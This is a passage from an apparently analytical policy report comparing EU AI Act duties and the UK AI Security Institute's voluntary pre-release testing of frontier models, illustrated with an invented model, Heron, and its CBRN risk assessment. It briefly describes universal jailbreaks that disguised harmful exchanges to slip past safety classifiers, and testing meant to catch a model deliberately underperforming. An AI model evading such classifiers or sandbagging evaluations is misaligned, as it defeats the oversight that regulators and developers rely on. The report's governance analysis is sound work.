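The provider may argue that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It could present benchmark results or forecasts showing that Heron will be much weaker than the leading models. Filters that stop Heron from answering dangerous questions would not support the argument, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a risk, not as a reason to exclude a model from the class of systemic-risk models.

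The standard for "high-impact" rises as models improve, because it refers to the most advanced models at the time. In a few years, a company could argue that a new model as good at biology as the best models of 2025 no longer meets it. The company might win that argument even though the model would be as useful to an attacker as the 2025 models were.

### What does the Act itself require?

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks. They must also meet the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover technical documentation, copyright, a public summary of the training content and, for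 foreign companies, a representative in the EU.

The evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This is hard to apply to biological uplift because the studies so far differ in their tasks, participants and measures. The article does not specify how many tests a provider needs or how much risk is too much. The rule that a provider must hold back a model whose risk is too high comes from the Code, not the article.

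### Heron's safety framework and risk scenarios

Suppose Heron's provider has signed the Code. It must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how the company manages systemic risk. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March, it must approve the framework by 29 March and at least two weeks before Heron's release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval, and review the framework at least once a year after the release.

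The framework defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards each tier would require. In it, the company estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The company also has to explain whether governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to release a model. For example, if it considers private advice from AISI, it would describe that arrangement here.

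Next, the provider identifies Heron's risks. It has some freedom on most subjects, but every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A provider must assess CBRN even if it built its model for office work.

The Code defines the CBRN risk as the risk of enabling attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The definition covers every stage from the design of a weapon or material to its use. The part about barriers fits the novices in the uplift studies. The part about impact also covers people who already have the skills, such as the states and well-resourced groups that worry Filippa Lentzos, so a provider that tested Heron only on beginners would have examined only part of the risk. The Code does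 not say how large an increase must be to count as significant.

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how it might occur. One scenario for Heron might involve an untrained person who seeks help with a known agent over several months. Another might involve a trained team that wants to solve a specific technical problem. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and the provider decides what is appropriate.

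### Which evidence does the Code ask for?

The provider must gather evidence that does not depend on Heron, for instance from scientific literature, past incidents or interviews with experts. It must also evaluate Heron with at least state-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities. Finally, it must model how each scenario could unfold and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

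The Code gives question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of possible methods, along with substitutes for tests that would involve classified material, but none is compulsory. A provider can in principle assess Heron's biological risk without human participants if it can defend that choice as state of the art. The provider can also express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

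Quality requirements limit this freedom. Tests need internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result also applies outside it) and reproducibility. The Code suggests that providers can show internal validity through, for example, sufficiently large samples and measures of statistical power. Anthropic's small comparison of chemists with and without its model would look weak by that standard.

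Testers also have to draw out the model's full abilities. They must work at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenarios would, give Heron the kinds of tools that real users are likely to give it, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. The testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the field. A relevant PhD or three years of relevant work would indicate suitable expertise.

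The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. That would be enough for question sets, protocol writing and attempts to break safeguards, but the Active Site trial gave novices eight weeks for laboratory work alone. A provider that wanted to run such a trial before release would have to start much earlier, probably with an unfinished version of the model.

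The provider does not have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. During development it can use lighter tests, such as automated question sets, at points it chose in advance. It must complete a full assessment before it releases Heron, and another if later events undermine that assessment's conclusions.

### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable?

The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For CBRN risk, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier higher than Heron has reached. The provider must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. The Code sets no common maximum level of risk for all companies.

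Reaching a risk tier doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, is largely based on the Code. In an earlier version, METR defined an unacceptable tier as one at which the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". Under that definition, a company could still release a model that reached such a tier if it considered its safeguards adequate.

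Suppose Heron's provider sets its threshold at a tripling of novices' success rate on a certain laboratory task, and its trial turns out like the earlier invented one with 80 novices. The estimated uplift is 1.75, well below the threshold, but the confidence interval extends to about 3.7. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for this uncertainty, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail, but it does not specify how wide the margin should be. A cautious provider would treat the threshold as crossed because the interval includes 3. Another might rely on the central estimate and argue that the task was easier than making a weapon. Each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

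If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed as planned and must withhold Heron, restrict access or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. This is the strictest rule in the chapter, but its effect depends on where the provider set its threshold for unacceptable risk. The AI Office doesn't have to accept that threshold, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to Samwald and colleagues. The Office can ask for information, run its own evaluations, demand changes and impose fines.

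### Safeguards and protection of the weights

Heron's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. The Code suggests filtering the training data, blocking dangerous questions and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving some users access before others. It asks providers to recognise the value of methods that reduce biological risk without making the model much less useful in medicine. The Code sets no minimum for how long a safeguard should hold, so it is unclear whether even the seven hours that AISI's experts once needed to break one would be enough.

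The provider must test how well the safeguards work, and test them more rigorously the more its decision depends on them. If Heron would be unacceptable without its biological filters, a few attempts to bypass them would not be enough.

Heron's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, also need protection, because a thief could run the model without the filters. The provider must name the attackers it wants to keep out. These must include insiders, capable non-state groups and "other expected threat actors". The Code describes such a non-state group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and an existing infrastructure for attacks. The provider judges which other actors to expect, and these could include hostile states.

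Required measures include encryption, background checks, limits on staff access and an inventory of every copy of the weights. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The commitment ends when the provider publishes the weights. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

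### When must an outsider test the model?

For a model like Heron, the Code requires qualified independent external evaluators to test each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. A company that had outsiders test only Heron's hacking skills would therefore still need an external evaluation for CBRN. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models, be able to keep dangerous or confidential information secure, and be financially and operationally independent of the provider. These criteria do not appear to rule out a public body such as AISI, so a voluntary British test might help a company meet its European commitments. Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, time and resources, on the same terms as internal teams.

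There are two exceptions. One lets a provider go ahead without an external test if it looks early for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of an adequate search. The provider must still account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter in chemistry and biology, where few organisations have both the necessary expertise and experience of testing AI.

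The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model with regard to the same risk. Heron would qualify for CBRN only if it met three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different CBRN scenario for Heron than for the reference model.
- Heron scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of ability relevant to CBRN, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
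- The provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, for instance weaker safeguards.

The reference model must normally have had a full assessment under the Code, but models already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025 do not need one. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. OpenAI might therefore be able to use o3, which was already on sale then, as the reference for a new model of similar ability, even though o3 had already outperformed most virology experts on troubleshooting questions. The exception spares companies from testing every minor model again, but it also makes judgements from 2025 a baseline for later ones.

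A model in this category is also exempt from the requirement to give independent evaluators access after release. For other models, providers must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Providers must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

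### The Model Report

The provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases Heron. The report describes the model and explains in detail why the provider considers each risk acceptable, what the safety margin is, and what conditions would make the risk unacceptable. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, explains how the testers ran and scored them, and compares them with human results where these exist. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

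For each relevant evaluation, the provider provides at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. These could help a specialist at the AI Office see whether a "biological planning" test required real planning or only textbook knowledge. Five samples are too few to show how often the model gives dangerous help, but the Office can ask for more.

The provider attaches any reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it has to show that one of the exceptions applied. It must also outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them. That exception could matter for CBRN, because an American company might have to remove results that its government has classified.

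If the AI Office believes that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The Code does not require the provider to wait for the Office to read or approve the report before release.

The provider must update the report when something materially undermines its reasoning, such as a new tool that makes Heron better at laboratory planning or a jailbreak that defeats its biological filters. If the provider makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also send an update every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as similarly safe for every identified risk.

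### Serious incidents

The provider must also watch for harm after release, for example through user reports, news coverage and analysis of how people use the model. The Code sets different deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

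| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

CBRN incidents have no reporting category of their own. If someone used Heron to make a toxin and killed a person with it, the provider would have 10 days to report the incident, or 15 days if the victims fell seriously ill but survived. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

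If the police arrested someone who had used Heron to plan an attack but had not harmed anyone, the Code would call this a near miss, and the deadlines in the table would not apply. The provider might still have to update Heron's Model Report if the incident undermined the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, but only within a "reasonable" time. This is a gap for biological weapons, because governments would want to learn about the first serious attempt before it succeeds.

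### What changes when a company signs?

When a company signs the Code, the AI Office will focus its supervision on whether the company follows it, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

A provider that has not signed the Code must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission expects such a provider to report the measures it has taken and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. A company without external biological testing, for instance, would have to explain what it did instead and why that was enough. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information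 and for access to their models.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller companies to which the Safety and Security chapter may never apply. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has made the same CBRN commitments as the others but must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations.

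Meta declined to sign the code. It still had not signed in January 2026, and neither had the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of these companies was on the Commission's list in September, nor was Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. Meta did sign the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as the European Commission announced in 2026.

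The Code is meant to be temporary. Once European standards bodies have produced harmonised standards, companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply, a presumption the Code doesn't give them. The Commission could also make a code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, so the Code might not remain voluntary.

### What does the public get to see?

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. For Heron, the summary would describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. The provider may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

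The AI Office keeps the rest confidential, including the full test results, the sample answers and the incident reports. The Code does not require the public summary to include even harmless figures, such as the number of participants in an uplift study. A summary could satisfy the Code yet give outsiders less information than the system cards Anthropic and OpenAI already publish.

Independent evaluators who get access after release may be a better source, because they can publish their findings. Under the disclosure rules that providers have to adopt, a company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. It can ask for longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk, and companies could often make that argument about biology.

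## How reliably does each side get access to new models?

### What developers promised Britain

Britain's access to unreleased models began with a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that they would give the British government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a session with a wider group of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, ended with a chair's statement on safety testing. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to build up their own ability to test models for risks to national security and society, both before and after release. The statement did not specify how early testers should get a model or which version they should get.

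In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to define when a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how they would do this. They did not promise to give models to AISI. Under the commitments, they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers, their home governments, or other bodies those governments consider suitable. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so, read literally, this gave the US government a say in whether AISI was a suitable tester for their models. That seemed a formality in 2024, when the British and American institutes were working closely together.

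The British government then signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both are mostly about using AI in public services and the economy, but they also provide for cooperation with the AI Security Institute on security research. A research memorandum with Google DeepMind followed. These memoranda record what the parties intend to do, and none of the three obliges the company to deliver every new model by a certain date.

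No British court or regulator can enforce any of these promises. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. A company that breaks its word doesn't risk a fine, but it risks bad publicity and loses AISI's findings about its model. Some companies value those findings.

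### Early complaints, and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The first complaints came in April 2024, within six months of Bletchley, when Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given AISI anything close to pre-release access. The difficulty was partly practical, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, and American companies did not want separate tests in every country that set up an institute.

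Access improved in the summer of 2024. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and later that year AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1. Both joint exercises included biological tests. American involvement helped Britain get access at the time, because a company could satisfy two governments with one round of testing.

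The next public dispute concerned Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published safety documentation only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. According to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), Google had shared the model with AISI only after the March release. Google said it had kept its commitments.

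The two sides could disagree because the commitments do not specify whether an "experimental" release to the public counts as deployment. The label makes no difference to someone who wants help with a weapon. But Google could correctly point out that the Seoul text included no promise to let AISI test models before release.

AISI publishes no list of the models it received before release, so it is hard to tell how typical the Gemini case was. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April 2026 that AISI had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. That count was probably out of date, because AISI had reported testing more than 30 models four months earlier. It still suggests that for a good part of its history, AISI ran most of its tests after release.

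### Mythos Preview: Britain tests while the EU waits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Instead of putting it on general sale, the company gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other, unnamed organisations so that they could repair their software before such abilities became common.

AISI had Mythos Preview from the start. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute had tested the model and had already acted on the findings, and AISI published its assessment of the model's cyber capabilities within about a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten (Shah, 2026,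 *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic was evidently still giving the institute updates after the launch.

European authorities had much less access. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, which it had not been able to test. The AI Office was also in contact with Anthropic. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee in May that these talks had not produced access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing in the Parliament, citing short notice.

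There are two explanations for the difference. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the market, which would have triggered binding obligations. The Decoder puts more weight on expertise. AISI had the technical staff and had worked with the developers for several years, while the AI Office was struggling to hire specialists on the Commission's pay scales.

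Both explanations are probably right. Without a duty to share an unreleased model, a company can choose whom to trust with it, and AISI was the more useful partner. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it is less likely that the company was refusing to work with the EU in general.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered access to a new model with similar cyber abilities. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the company's talks with the Commission, made the offer in writing. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

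### The American government takes control of the queue

Until June 2026 the developers decided who got access to their models first. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Security leaders had asked for an end to the controls, which put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

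The controls barred foreign nationals from the models. On its face, that ban would have covered most of AISI's staff, but neither government has said whether the institute had an exemption. The same month, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models before anyone else, up to 30 days ahead of release. The order did not create a formal licence.

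On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The FT also said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, but Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to be an earlier case. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, which fits the record better, at least since mid-2024.

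Anthropic gave no public reason. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. A likely explanation emerged three weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The aim of the request was to secure American computer systems before allies received the models.

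A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy allowed exceptions or quick reviews, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. The Cabinet Office pointed to that test when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1.

The hold ended after British lobbying. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, so developers could again share models with AISI without going against the White House. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access.

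Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports on 24 September and 11 October. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released 40 days before the reversal. The reversal only removed an obstacle and did not oblige Anthropic to hand over the model. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has announced a handover.

Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Even before the White House request became public, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI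 as a security asset.

I think McBride is right about the direction of change but too confident about its speed. The administration backed down within weeks, with little visible harm to Britain. American officials also benefit from AISI's work because, as former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out, the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart.

### Which models have the testers had since September?

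ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received its first two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, in the second week of September. That was about a week after GPT-6 Astra's release and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Since then, the public record of both sides' access has been incomplete.

| Models | Release in 2026 | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected American organisations | No test before release | No access by mid-September |
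| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release | Access within about a week |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed | No public report |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | By 11 November | Tested, with results in the system card | No public report |

The three models were released on 22 September, two days before the White House request became public. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted their launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. This was an inference from Politico's report, and neither company had confirmed it. AISI may have tested all, some or none of the three models.

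The evidence for Mythos 5.2 is better. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the model's system card has a section on testing by AISI. Developers publish these cards when they launch a model, so AISI probably had Mythos 5.2 beforehand. In September, The Next Web had suggested that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 was an exception. However, the section on AISI's work is in the part of the card about alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), not the part about biological threats.

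It is unclear why ENISA got access to Mythos 5. The agency began testing the model less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, which suggests that the prospect of a formal demand helped. But Anthropic had agreed to the arrangement in principle in June, before the office had those powers, and 30 members of the European Parliament had called for it in May. The American export controls may also have caused some of the delay. The Commission has not said whether its pressure was decisive, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

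### The EU's legal route to a model

The Next Web describes ENISA's tests as an early application of Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article covers only providers' duties. The Commission's right to examine a model comes from Article 92, and nothing suggests that it formally used this power for ENISA, a separate agency with its own tasks.

Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds:

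- It wants to check whether the provider complies with the Act, and the documents and answers it has already requested are insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the Scientific Panel has issued a formal alert about the model.

On the first ground, the Office has to ask for information before it can ask for the model. If a Model Report describes the biological tests vaguely, the Office might ask questions, and if the answers are evasive, it might evaluate the model. The second ground is more direct, and the Office does not have to suspect a breach of the law to use it. It covers only models with systemic risk, but those matter most for biological and chemical risk. An alert from the panel would strengthen the Office's case, but the wording does not require one.

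The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. It may also hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards, before the Commission requests access. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, so it does not need to employ virologists itself.

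The Act sets no standard deadline for handing over the model, and the Commission chooses one for each request. Even a short deadline would add to the time needed to consult the Board and for any dialogue or earlier request for information. Article 92 therefore looks better suited to careful investigation of a model already in use than to a quick check in the week before launch.

#### Can it reach a model before release?

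The AI Office probably cannot demand access to a model that is still under development and has no users outside the company. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider places a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then.

This is slightly at odds with the duty to notify the Commission early, which means the Office can know about a model for months before its launch. During that time it can discuss the model with the provider, but a provider that refused to give it access would have a good legal argument.

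However, a model can be "on the market" without a public launch. The Act's definition includes supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. If one of the 40 unnamed organisations that received Mythos Preview was a European company, the Commission could have argued that the model was already on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use also counts if it is essential for providing a product or service in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there, as The Decoder notes.

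Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely within the company on 24 February, about six weeks before the announcement. The Act might have applied from that date if Anthropic's engineers needed the model to run a service that European customers paid for, but probably not if they used it only to help with research. An outsider can't easily find out how they used it, and the Commission would have to establish this before it could rely on the rule. In April the Commission said only that it was examining what EU law implied for the model.

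It would be easier to identify which company to ask for access. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview names its subsidiary Anthropic Ireland as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

Access would be harder to secure if Washington prohibited the export of a model and the Commission demanded to see it, because the developer could not obey both. The developer could avoid the conflict by keeping the model out of Europe, which would also weaken the Commission's claim to access. The EU's right is strongest for models that a company wants to sell in Europe, but the company already has most reason to cooperate on those. Article 92 adds least for a powerful model that its developer or the American government wants to restrict to a few American users, and AISI is also least sure of getting access to such a model.

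### What the disputes mean for chemical and biological tests

Most of these disputes were about cyber capability. Governments wanted Mythos because it could break into computer systems, ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, and the White House wanted time to secure American networks. No developer is publicly known to have refused AISI a model because of what a chemical or biological test might find.

Biological and chemical tests depend on the same access as cyber tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for CBRN risk, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The system card does not name the organisations in that passage, so it doesn't establish that AISI ran the CBRN tests, but it shows that one handover can serve several kinds of test. A government that blocks the handover to protect its computer networks would therefore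 also prevent the biological tests.

The American reason for delaying access is weak for biological risks. A few weeks' head start lets engineers repair software before more people get a model that can attack it. But no country can fix its vulnerability to a pathogen in a few weeks, so the delay deprives allies of information while giving the United States little extra protection.

AISI also lost access when an independent check of Mythos 5.1 would have been especially useful. In June Anthropic had judged that the previous version, Mythos 5, could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, but it had doubts about that judgement.

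Delayed access harms some tests more than others. It does the most harm to attempts to break a model's safeguards, because the developer can use the findings only if they arrive in time to make changes. Laboratory studies with novices take so long that steady access matters more for them than early access.

Which version of a model testers can access also matters. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its additional filters for biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, when a biology question triggers the filter, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Someone who tested Fable 5 through an ordinary account might therefore be measuring the older model on the most important questions. For its own red-teaming and uplift trials, Anthropic used a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Outside testers need a similar version to measure capability.

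If the AI Office waited for a public release and bought a subscription, it could test Fable 5's safeguards but not the model's full biological capability. Article 92 could give it more access, since "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover a version without safeguards, but the Commission would probably have to ask for that version specifically. ENISA received Mythos 5, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration, and ENISA's cybersecurity work does not give the EU a biological test.

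## How far does each approach constrain developers?

A government can constrain a developer by making it disclose what it knows about a model, test the model, or add safeguards, or by stopping a release. EU law provides for all four measures. AISI cannot impose any of them, but developers have strengthened their biological safeguards after British tests.

| Constraint | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
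| Disclosure | Developers decide what to share | Providers must report to the AI Office, and the Commission can demand more |
| Testing | Developers can invite AISI to test | Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
| Safeguards | AISI recommends improvements | Providers must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can require specific measures |
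| Release | AISI cannot prevent it | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and in urgent cases keep it off the market |

### How can AISI change what developers do?

AISI influences developers mainly by telling them about weaknesses early. A company that learns of a jailbreak a month before launch can retrain its filters and ask AISI to attack them again. If it learns of the jailbreak from a newspaper after launch, it must fix the problem while customers, and possibly attackers, are using the model.

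OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had been attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and had sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers, the smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

The same month, Anthropic described how AISI and its American counterpart had attacked the classifiers on its Claude models. Anthropic had built these classifiers mainly to block help with CBRN weapons. The testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not detect them. Anthropic said it had restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind the jailbreak.

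Both accounts come from the companies, which choose what to publish about their own safety work. They show that AISI's findings led to changes, but not how much harder the safeguards became to break. Anthropic was also getting advice from the American institute, so the changes can't all be credited to AISI. AISI reports that one model took 10 minutes of expert work to break and a later one took more than seven hours. These figures are consistent with outside testing helping, but they don't separate the effect of AISI's advice from that of the developers' own work.

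AISI can also put pressure on companies by publishing its results, but it does this less for biology than for cyber attacks, where it names the models. It did not name the developer whose biological safeguards lasted 10 minutes, so that developer did not have to answer for the result in public. Naming the model would have helped attackers choose one, which is a good reason for anonymity. A more awkward reason is that a developer AISI embarrasses might not share its next model.

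AISI's access to the prime minister and its ties to the security agencies give companies another reason to listen to it. A company that ignored a serious warning about biological weapons would risk its relationship with the government, including any work on public services, and give ministers a reason to legislate. But the relationship can also weaken the pressure, because a government that hopes for investment and better public services may not want to quarrel with the company that provides them.

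#### What happens when the developer disagrees?

Suppose AISI tests Heron, the invented model from the discussion of EU law above, and breaks its biological filters after seven hours of expert work. The provider replies that few attackers have such skills, and that it would notice the attempts and close the account. AISI answers that once a single jailbreak is published, everyone else can use it without doing that work. Both arguments are reasonable, and in Britain the provider decides which to act on. AISI can take its concerns to ministers or publish them, but it can't delay the launch.

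Every system AISI had tested by December 2025 had a universal jailbreak. If developers had treated every such jailbreak as a reason to keep a model off the market, they would have had to withdraw all of these systems. Disagreements about how much weakness is tolerable must therefore be common, at least implicitly.

Critics can do little when a company refuses to back down. In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, parliamentarians protested about access and documentation, but their protest had no legal consequences for Google. AISI would have no more power in a dispute about a biological test result.

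If Heron's provider has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it may still have to act on the finding. A jailbreak that defeats Heron's biological filters can oblige the provider to reassess the risk and update its Model Report. A private British finding could therefore have legal consequences in the EU that it does not have in the UK.

### What can the AI Office require?

The AI Office also prefers to start with private talks. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first choice for assessing compliance. The Office began these talks in 2025 to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks, but the guidance gives no examples of what they have changed. If the talks are not enough, the Office may use its formal powers, whereas AISI has no comparable powers.

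#### Information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

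In Heron's case, the Commission could ask how many people took part in a biological uplift trial, how many in each group succeeded, and which results the provider left out of its Model Report. AISI couldn't force a developer to reveal this information.

#### Evaluation

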